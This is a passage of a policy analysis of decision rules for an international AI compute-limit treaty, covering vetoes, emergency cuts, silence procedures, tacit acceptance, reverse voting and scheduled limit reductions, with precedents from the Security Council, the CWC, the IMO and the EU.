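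### Whether two vetoes make decisions faster

If the United States and China both want a change, their vetoes don't prevent it. Their representatives could agree on a new limit in a day, without having to persuade eighteen other governments.

A council of two is faster than consensus because fewer states hold a veto, but it is not faster than a majority vote. In the September draft, the council votes after 24 hours, and if one state is reluctant, supporters of a cut can seek another state's vote instead. In the November draft, the council has only two members, and supporters need both.

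Coleman's power to act, the share of all combinations of members that can pass a proposal, shows the difference.

| Council | Combinations that can pass a proposal |
|---|---|
| September draft: 15 members, simple majority | 50% |
| November draft: the United States and China | 25% |
| Three members, each with a veto | 12.5% |
| Five members, each with a veto | 3.1% |
| Security Council: 15 members, five vetoes | 2.6% |

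The ranking of the councils is more useful than the percentages, which assume that every vote is a coin toss and so understate how capable all the councils would be in practice. The Security Council passes far more than 2.6% of its drafts, partly because governments seldom propose drafts they expect to fail.

A veto does the most harm when the objection is persistent. In the earlier example, in which two vetoes let 64% of revisions through, a cut that failed could pass a few months later. But a government that rejects compute limits in principle will vote the same way at every meeting, so meeting more often would not help. If an American administration blocked every cut during a four-year term, the limit would loosen by a factor of 81 at the threefold rate and by about 1,300 at the sixfold rate. According to Security Council Report (2026), disagreements among the permanent members blocked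 effective action on Syria for well over a decade.

A veto holder may also refuse a change for reasons unrelated to its content. China vetoed UN missions in Guatemala in 1997 and North Macedonia in 1999 because both countries had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Taiwan would matter even more to a compute body because it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. China might still hold up a revision because of how the agency described Taiwan or dealt with its officials.

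Bargaining over several issues at once can also end a deadlock. From 1946, the Western powers and the Soviet Union blocked each other's candidates for UN membership, until in 1955 they agreed to admit sixteen states together. In a compute body, China might accept a lower limit in return for easier access to chips for permitted uses, but nine years would be too long to wait for such a deal.

The argument for two vetoes therefore depends on whether both governments want the limit to work. Abecassis and the other drafters compare their agreement to a defensive coalition and cite former rivals that allied against an urgent common threat. The comparison is reasonable when such a coalition forms, but the cooperation may not last. The Security Council's permanent members had just won a war together when they founded it, and within a year they were vetoing one another's proposals.

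### What each added veto holder costs

The November draft allows the council to grow and anticipates that states with significant power, or with "specific leverage over AI development", may join the United States and China. MIRI more cautiously describes the council's members as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries.

Adding a veto holder multiplies the share of revisions that pass by the new holder's approval rate, if it votes independently of the others. If Britain, France and Russia joined the council with vetoes and each independently approved 95% of revisions, the share that passes would fall from 64% to 55%. If Russia approved only half, the share would fall to 29%. The effect therefore depends more on which states join than on how many do, and a state with a grievance against other members would reduce the share most. Russia's use of the consensus rule in the Wassenaar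 Arrangement is a good reason to expect it to be such a state.

In return for a veto, the council gains whatever the new member would otherwise withhold. In the test case, the three medium-sized states together hold 6% of computing capacity, which hardly justifies three vetoes. The Netherlands would have a better claim than its number of chips suggests, because it is home to ASML, which MIRI notes is the single company that makes the machines used to produce most AI chips. But the Dutch government could control those machines under the agreement without a veto over the compute limit, and it might accept something less, such as a seat in the council's debates.

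Vetoes are also hard to remove. Amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by all five permanent members, so each can block the removal of its own veto. The November draft would have the same effect because amendments need the consent of every council member. Future members would inherit a list of great powers chosen in the year of the treaty. If a Gulf state later became a leading AI developer, the existing members could deny it a veto, and it could then decide not to join.

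One solution is to give a state a seat before deciding whether it gets a veto. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, want permanent seats on the Security Council. According to a United Nations transcript, they have offered not to use a veto until the matter is decided at a review after fifteen years. A compute body could admit new council members on similar terms but hold the review much sooner, perhaps after two years. A state that expected to be refused a veto at the review would probably ask for something else in return.

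### Why other states would accept limits they cannot vote on

Almost all parties to the November draft would have no vote on the limit. The council could choose some of these parties to attend its debates and see sensitive information. To train a model above 10²² FLOP, a laboratory in any member country would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Under the September draft, every state could at least vote in the yearly conference and stand for election to the council.

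The November draft concentrates power much more than the Security Council does, according to Abe's measure, which adds up the squares of the members' shares of power on the Deegan-Packel index. The measure is about 0.08 for the Security Council, the same as for a body of twelve equal members, and 0.5 for a council of two. The Security Council's figure is low for a body with five vetoes because the Deegan-Packel index gives elected members more weight than other power indices do. Even so, the Security Council's elected members have some influence, while the other parties in the November draft have none.

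States have nevertheless joined unequal treaties before. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties, although it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues model much of their text on it. Their agreement would be fairer in that the same compute limit would apply to every party, including the United States and China. The other parties would also pay nothing towards the regular budget.

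Only the United States and China could veto the agency's exemptions from the limit, so other governments might reasonably suspect that American and Chinese companies would receive most of them. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty's unequal terms have not satisfied every country either. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea left.

The drafters expect nearly all states to follow the two leaders, because members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, while outsiders would be cut off from advanced chips and could face sanctions. In the joining condition, these penalties lower *o*, the value of staying out. These incentives would probably persuade a small state that imports its chips to join. But a cautious government might hesitate, because to leave it would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

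Governments that are pressured into signing may not cooperate much. The agreement relies on governments to find hidden chips and monitor researchers on their own territory, and a government that had no say in the rules might do this half-heartedly. Giving the other parties a vote on exemptions, or on the choice of inspectors, would address part of the objection without adding a veto over the limit.

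### The test case and the decision to join

In this comparison, the five members with the most computing capacity hold the September draft's permanent seats, and ten of the fifteen small states hold the elected seats. The middle column applies the Security Council's rule to the same fifteen members. The result for line-up C depends on how many of the ten objectors win seats, so the table treats the elected members as drawn at random.

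| Line-up | September draft | Security Council rule | November draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: United States opposed | passes | fails | fails |
| B: China opposed | passes | fails | fails |
| C: ten developing states opposed | 83% chance of passing | 43% chance of passing | passes |
| D: United States and five other developed states opposed | passes | fails | fails |

Under the November draft, the cut passes only in C, and the same is true when votes are weighted by computing capacity and the threshold is 85%. The ten objectors have no vote, so they cannot stop it. The Security Council's rule gives them some protection, because a cut needs the support of four of the ten elected members as well as the great powers. Under the September draft, the cut usually passes in C and always passes in the other three line-ups. In A and D, however, it depends on the United States obeying a decision it voted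 against.

Unlike the 85% rule, these vetoes would not give either government more influence for building more chips, or require anyone to count chips before a vote. They would also make China formally equal to the United States, which weighted votes would not. Some American politicians would object to that equality because the United States has much more computing capacity.

For both states, *c* would be zero for revisions. President Trump's complaint about globalist regulation would also be weaker, because the body could not adopt a new limit over American opposition. But a veto over changes does not protect a state from the rules it accepts at the start. The November draft's initial limit would bind American developers immediately, and Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for many American training runs below it. The Senate might well regard that as a Chinese veto over American companies,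 and China could make the same complaint about American inspectors.

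## What happens when the body does not decide

A veto protects its holder only if nothing changes when the body fails to agree. In most of the bodies described so far, the default, meaning the limit that applies without agreement, is the old limit, so opponents of a cut get their way whenever the body deadlocks. In December 2026, for example, a handful of governments delayed the shipping framework again without having to defeat it, although most countries backed its core design, according to the World Resources Institute.

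A treaty can keep the old limit in force until members vote to change it, or it can let a proposed cut take effect unless members vote to reject it. Suppose the twenty-member body needs 14 votes for any decision. Under the first rule, supporters of a cut need 14 votes, so seven opponents can block it. Under the second, the opponents need the 14 votes, and seven supporters are enough to let the cut take effect.

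If the body does not decide, a compute limit can either stay the same or fall automatically, and neither default is neutral. An unchanged limit allows more capable models over time as training methods improve. Advocates of limits can fairly argue that automatic cuts, which could hold capability roughly constant, are the real status quo, but a government whose companies had to shrink their training runs every year would probably disagree.

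### Thirty-day emergency changes

Both AI drafts make a temporary exception to the default. The director-general, who heads the agency, may change the compute limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. For example, if a laboratory published a method that tripled efficiency overnight, the director-general could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

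| Day | September draft (15 members) | November draft (the United States and China) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cut takes effect | The cut takes effect |
| 1 to 30 | The council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then votes; eight votes confirm the cut if everyone attends | Both governments must approve the cut |
| 31 | The old limit returns if the council has not confirmed the cut | The old limit returns if either government has withheld approval |

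Thirty days gives the September council enough time to vote, but opponents of the cut who expect to lose could prevent a vote by staying away. The council needs ten members for a quorum, so six absences would be enough. In line-up C, with small states again winning the elected seats at random, the cut has an 83% chance of surviving if the objectors attend and an 8% chance if they boycott the meeting. Drafters could prevent this by keeping an emergency cut in force until the council votes on it.

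In the November draft, the emergency power only postpones the effect of a veto. If China refuses to approve the cut, the old limit returns on day 31, and a developer with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by about day 42. The month's delay is still useful if the two governments need time to examine the evidence.

Neither draft forbids the director-general from issuing the same order again on day 31. In the September draft, the council could respond by dismissing the director-general with a two-thirds vote. In the November draft, dismissal apparently requires consensus, so an objecting government could not do it alone. Each council member has a general veto over the agency's decisions, but Scher and colleagues do not specify whether it can end an emergency cut early. If it can't, a director-general with the support of one leading AI state could keep a cut in force indefinitely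 by renewing it every thirty days. A ban on renewing an order without new evidence would prevent this.

The November draft also gives the agency a way around the thirty-day limit. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the agency can pause a class of training runs until it considers them safe. A pause on all runs above 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP would have much the same effect as the cut, but with no expiry date. The general veto would presumably still apply.

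The November draft leaves the default for ordinary changes unclear. One article allows the agency to "modify" the limit through a process set out in another article, which mentions both agency proposals and vetoes over agency decisions. A change might therefore need approval from the United States and China, or it might take effect unless one of them vetoes it. The drafters write in their commentary that the agency's decisions must survive a veto, which fits the second reading. But under that reading, an emergency cut would need more support after thirty days than an ordinary cut ever does, which makes the first reading more plausible.

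The two readings give the same result when a government openly objects. They differ when a government has not decided, for instance because a new administration has yet to appoint the responsible officials. If a cut needs approval, the limit loosens by about 10% a month at the threefold rate until the government decides. If it needs only the absence of a veto, the cut applies in the meantime. A final treaty should specify which reading is correct and set a deadline for vetoes.

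### Silence as consent in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments already treat silence as consent for some technical changes to arms treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the convention.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, any party can propose a change to the lists. The director-general evaluates it within 60 days, and the 41-member executive council recommends adopting or rejecting it within 90 days of receiving it. The council's recommendation then stands unless a party objects within another 90 days. An approved change normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after the director-general announces it.

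A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties, where two-thirds of the votes can adopt it if consensus fails. Formal amendments to the convention are much harder to adopt, because one negative vote defeats them and every state that voted in favour must then ratify them. Drafters who wanted to copy the faster procedure would have to state that it covers the compute limit. Otherwise, an opponent could argue that the limit is too important to count as a technical matter.

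Parties first used this procedure to change the lists after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in England in March 2018. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The poison was one of the Novichok nerve agents, a family the lists did not yet include. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces what followed. The dates when the change was announced and took effect come from the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

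| Date | Step | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding Novichok agents | 0 |
| 14 January 2019 | The council recommends the proposal | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts this proposal and a Russian one | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The director-general announces the change | 420 |
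| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 600 |

In January, Russia had dissociated itself from the council's decision but let the other members reach consensus without it. Its real complaint seems to have been about its own rival package of five additions, which the council rejected by vote in February. According to a Canadian diplomat cited in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five did not meet the criteria, and Russia refused to drop it. Burundi objected to the package's rejection on the same day that Russia objected to the Western proposal.

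After months of talks, Russia submitted a modified package. The version in the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) lists four groups of chemicals. The conference adopted the package and the Western proposal together, by consensus. According to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position on the Western proposal after the other states had accepted the Russian package.

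Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect after about 360 days. The objection added eight months and gave Russia time to bargain. For a compute limit at the threefold rate, the same objection would have raised the delay factor from about 3 to about 6. This delay is long, but under consensus Russia could have demanded almost any concession in return for its agreement.

The delay did little harm in this case because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. By contrast, a training run below the compute limit would normally be legal until the limit changed. In August 2020, two months after the new chemical list took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was still not on it.

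A compute body could shorten all these periods, perhaps allowing ten days for objections. This would speed up changes that nobody strongly opposes. Under the silence procedure, a disputed cut would still go to a vote, and the result would again depend on the voting rule.

### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

The shipping agency's members also treat silence as consent, but one objection does not interrupt the process. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, governments have until a fixed date to object after a committee adopts a change to the technical rules. If too few object to block it, the change binds everyone except, usually, the objectors.

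Under the older method, explicit acceptance, an amendment usually needed formal consent from two-thirds of the parties. According to the IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted to the 1960 ship-safety convention between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect. Under tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. At the threefold annual rate, that wait would still give a delay factor of 5 to 9.

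Governments often fail to reply to requests for formal consent. Suppose eight of the twenty members accept a change, two object and ten do not reply. Under explicit acceptance, the change fails because it needs 14 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance, the ten silent members count as accepting, so the change passes unless the two objectors are very large.

Under MARPOL, the pollution convention, a change fails if at least a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records a typical case, in which nobody objected by 1 February 2005 and the change took effect six months later.

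These thresholds mattered in the dispute over the Net-Zero Framework. In October 2025 the United States, Saudi Arabia and other opponents asked for explicit acceptance, which would have made the framework easier to block even after adoption. Supporters replied that the agency had used tacit acceptance for more than 50 years, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. The shipping association BIMCO (2025) reports that many member states backed the request, while others insisted on the usual procedure.

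The tonnage threshold also made a narrow victory less useful. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* explains that supporters feared a narrow win would lack authority, because states with more than half of the tonnage could still have overturned it by objecting in writing. A government with a large ship register could so avoid an open confrontation at the meeting and object later.

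In the test case, the equivalent thresholds would be seven members or half of the computing capacity. As under the original Montreal rule, the United States could block a change alone but China could not. If members lowered the second threshold to 15% of capacity, each leading AI state would have a veto, but would have to object openly and on time to use it. That requirement could matter when a government is undecided or would rather not be blamed for blocking a change.

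### Reverse voting in the European Union

Since 2011, the EU has gone further by requiring a majority to stop a penalty. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, EU countries should keep their budget deficits below 3% of annual output, and those that use the euro risk fines if they repeatedly ignore instructions to reduce their deficits. Previously, a fine needed the approval of a qualified majority of finance ministers. Ministers from indebted countries were reluctant to punish one another, and the ministers never approved a fine.

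*The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'*, a 2014 article in the European Law Journal, links the reform of the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact to the pact's weak record. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) states that ministers should have only a limited role in decisions on sanctions. A fine proposed by the European Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days, so a minority that could previously block a fine can now prevent its rejection.

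Seng and Biesenbender (2012) expected this to substantially strengthen the Commission's power to punish countries. In 2016 the finance ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, which obliged the Commission to propose a penalty. Matthes, in *EU must take gloves off*, thought that the pact might finally be enforced, but the Commission proposed a fine of zero and the ministers accepted it.

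According to a summary on the legislative tracking site Parltrack, the Commission later acknowledged that it could not fully assess whether enforcement had become more effective, because no country had been sanctioned for breaking the reformed deficit rules. The absence of fines suggests that reverse voting did not make enforcement much firmer, although governments may have cut their deficits because they feared a fine. In another review, the Commission judged the reformed framework effective overall, but it was partly assessing its own work.

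The reform let the Commission avoid the stage at which reverse voting applies. Dermine and Larch (2023) note that the rules also let it give countries more time after unexpected economic events or in return for reforms. Seikel (2016) argues that reverse voting shifted power from the member states to the Commission, but the Commission also had reasons to be lenient. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said in 2016 that France had received extra leeway "because it is France".

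The head of an AI agency would face stronger pressure of the same kind. Under reverse voting, cuts would take effect unless members rejected them, so an American or Chinese government that lacked the votes to reject a cut would press the director-general not to propose it. Under the November draft, the director-general needs both governments' support to be appointed and to serve a second term. Reverse voting would therefore change little unless the treaty itself triggered the cuts.

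### A limit that falls on schedule

A treaty could do this with a formula. Suppose the limit starts at *L* and the drafters assume that efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years the limit is

*L* / *a*ᵗ

If the formula divides the limit by *a* each year and efficiency actually grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the treaty permits (*g* / *a*)ᵗ times the original effective computation. The table assumes that *a* is 3, which cuts the limit to a third every year.

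| Actual yearly gain | Fixed limit, after 1 year | Formula, after 1 year | Fixed limit, after 2 years | Formula, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 times | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 times | 6 | 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 60 times | 60 | 20 | 3,600 | 400 |

The formula keeps permitted capability constant only if algorithmic progress is threefold. If progress is sixfold, permitted capability still grows, but far more slowly than under a fixed limit. If progress is only twofold, for instance because a ban on algorithm research partly works, the treaty becomes stricter than members intended. The formula also would not adjust for a sudden breakthrough, so the body would still need an emergency power.

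Drafters could reduce these errors by having the agency measure *g* and update the formula every year. Scher and colleagues already propose that the agency monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to track algorithmic progress. But governments that could not vote on the limit would fight over the measurement instead. If the agency estimated sixfold progress rather than threefold, the next year's limit would be half as high.

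The formula would also need a floor. A limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls to a third of its value each year reaches 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in a week, and the body would then have to choose between more intrusive inspections and a looser limit.

The ozone treaty and the draft shipping framework both include schedules of this kind. Companies can plan for a published schedule, but AI developers could also use it to rush to finish their largest training runs before the next cut, and nobody could undo the resulting models. Monthly cuts of about 9% would give them less reason to rush than one large yearly cut.

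Members would still need a way to stop the schedule if it proved mistaken. Requiring 14 of 20 votes to stop it would protect the schedule from temporary pressure but give the two leading AI states little control. As a compromise, either state could be allowed to suspend the schedule once, for six months. At the threefold annual rate, a suspension would leave the limit about 1.7 times as high as scheduled, a far smaller increase than a permanent veto over cuts might cause.

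### Making cuts easier than increases

Instead of changing the default, a treaty could require fewer votes to lower the limit than to raise it. This follows from the drafters' view that a limit that is too high is harder to correct. If a cut needs *m* votes and an increase needs *n* in a body of twenty, the losing side cannot immediately reverse a cut as long as

*m* + *n* > 20

If a cut needs seven votes and an increase needs 14, the 13 members who opposed a cut that passed with seven votes are one vote short of reversing it. If an increase needed only 11 votes, they could restore the old limit at the next meeting, and the limit might move back and forth. Reverse voting also requires seven votes for a cut when rejecting one takes 14.

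A leading AI state would probably see such a rule as a ratchet. A minority of seven could lower the limit repeatedly, while a government that considered a cut a mistake would need 13 allies to undo it. A milder version, requiring 11 votes for a cut and 14 for an increase, would at least prevent a minority from imposing cuts.

The November draft also has a ratchet, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each training run above 10²² FLOP. If the United States blocked a cut to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP that China wanted, China's inspectors could withhold approval from every run above that level. This would have nearly the same effect as the cut, without a council decision.

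The United States could retaliate by refusing Chinese runs, until neither country could train anything above 10²² FLOP. Both governments would then have a reason to negotiate a limit they could accept, but they might equally abandon the treaty. The drafters seem to have intended these approvals as checks on individual runs, so a final text should specify the grounds on which an inspector may refuse a run.

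### Why a cut that always passes may drive members away

The defaults in this section produce very different results in the test case. The table shows those results if governments object wherever a procedure allows it and no emergency order is renewed.

| Line-up | Emergency cut in the November draft, after day 30 | Silence procedure, then 14 votes | Tacit acceptance after a vote of 14 | Cut stands unless 14 reject it |
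|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: United States opposed | lapses | passes after a delay | fails | passes, 1 against |
| B: China opposed | lapses | passes after a delay | passes | passes, 1 against |
| C: ten developing states opposed | stays | fails | fails | passes, 10 against |
| D: United States and five other developed states opposed | lapses | passes after a delay | fails | passes, 6 against |

Under reverse voting, the cut passes in all four line-ups and could take effect as soon as the period for rejecting it ended. No other rule in the comparison does this. In line-up C, where both leading AI states want the cut, they would probably choose this result. In the other three, at least one of them must obey a cut it opposes.

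Reverse voting therefore gives the United States and China very little protection. Suppose each of the other 19 members sides with the United States half the time, independently of the others. If a cut needs 14 votes to pass, the United States can block it about 97% of the time. If the cut takes effect unless 14 members vote to reject it, the United States can block it about 8% of the time. Even if the United States and China both opposed a cut, they would need twelve other states to reject it, so seven small states with less than 2% of the world's computing capacity could keep it in force.

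A faster procedure raises *b* in the joining condition, but reverse voting also raises *c*. The state in the earlier example, with a *b* of 10 and an *o* of 4, joined when it expected to lose one important vote in five. If it expects to lose two in five under reverse voting, *c* doubles from 4 to 8, and the state would join only if *b* exceeded 12.

The American statement against the shipping framework also rejected any international environmental agreement that unfairly burdens the United States, according to Offshore Energy's *US rejects IMO Net-Zero Framework, vows retaliation against its supporters* (2025). That framework needed two-thirds of the votes, whereas an AI treaty with reverse voting would let about a third of the members tighten limits on American companies. Few senators would likely support such a treaty.

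A fixed schedule might be easier to accept than reverse voting on an agency's proposals, because each government would know the cuts before it signed and no rival could add to them. But each government would still give up the power to stop those cuts later, when it might know much more about what AI can do. If the United States and China both refused to join on these terms, the body could easily pass every cut, but its limits would cover only 10% of the world's computing capacity.
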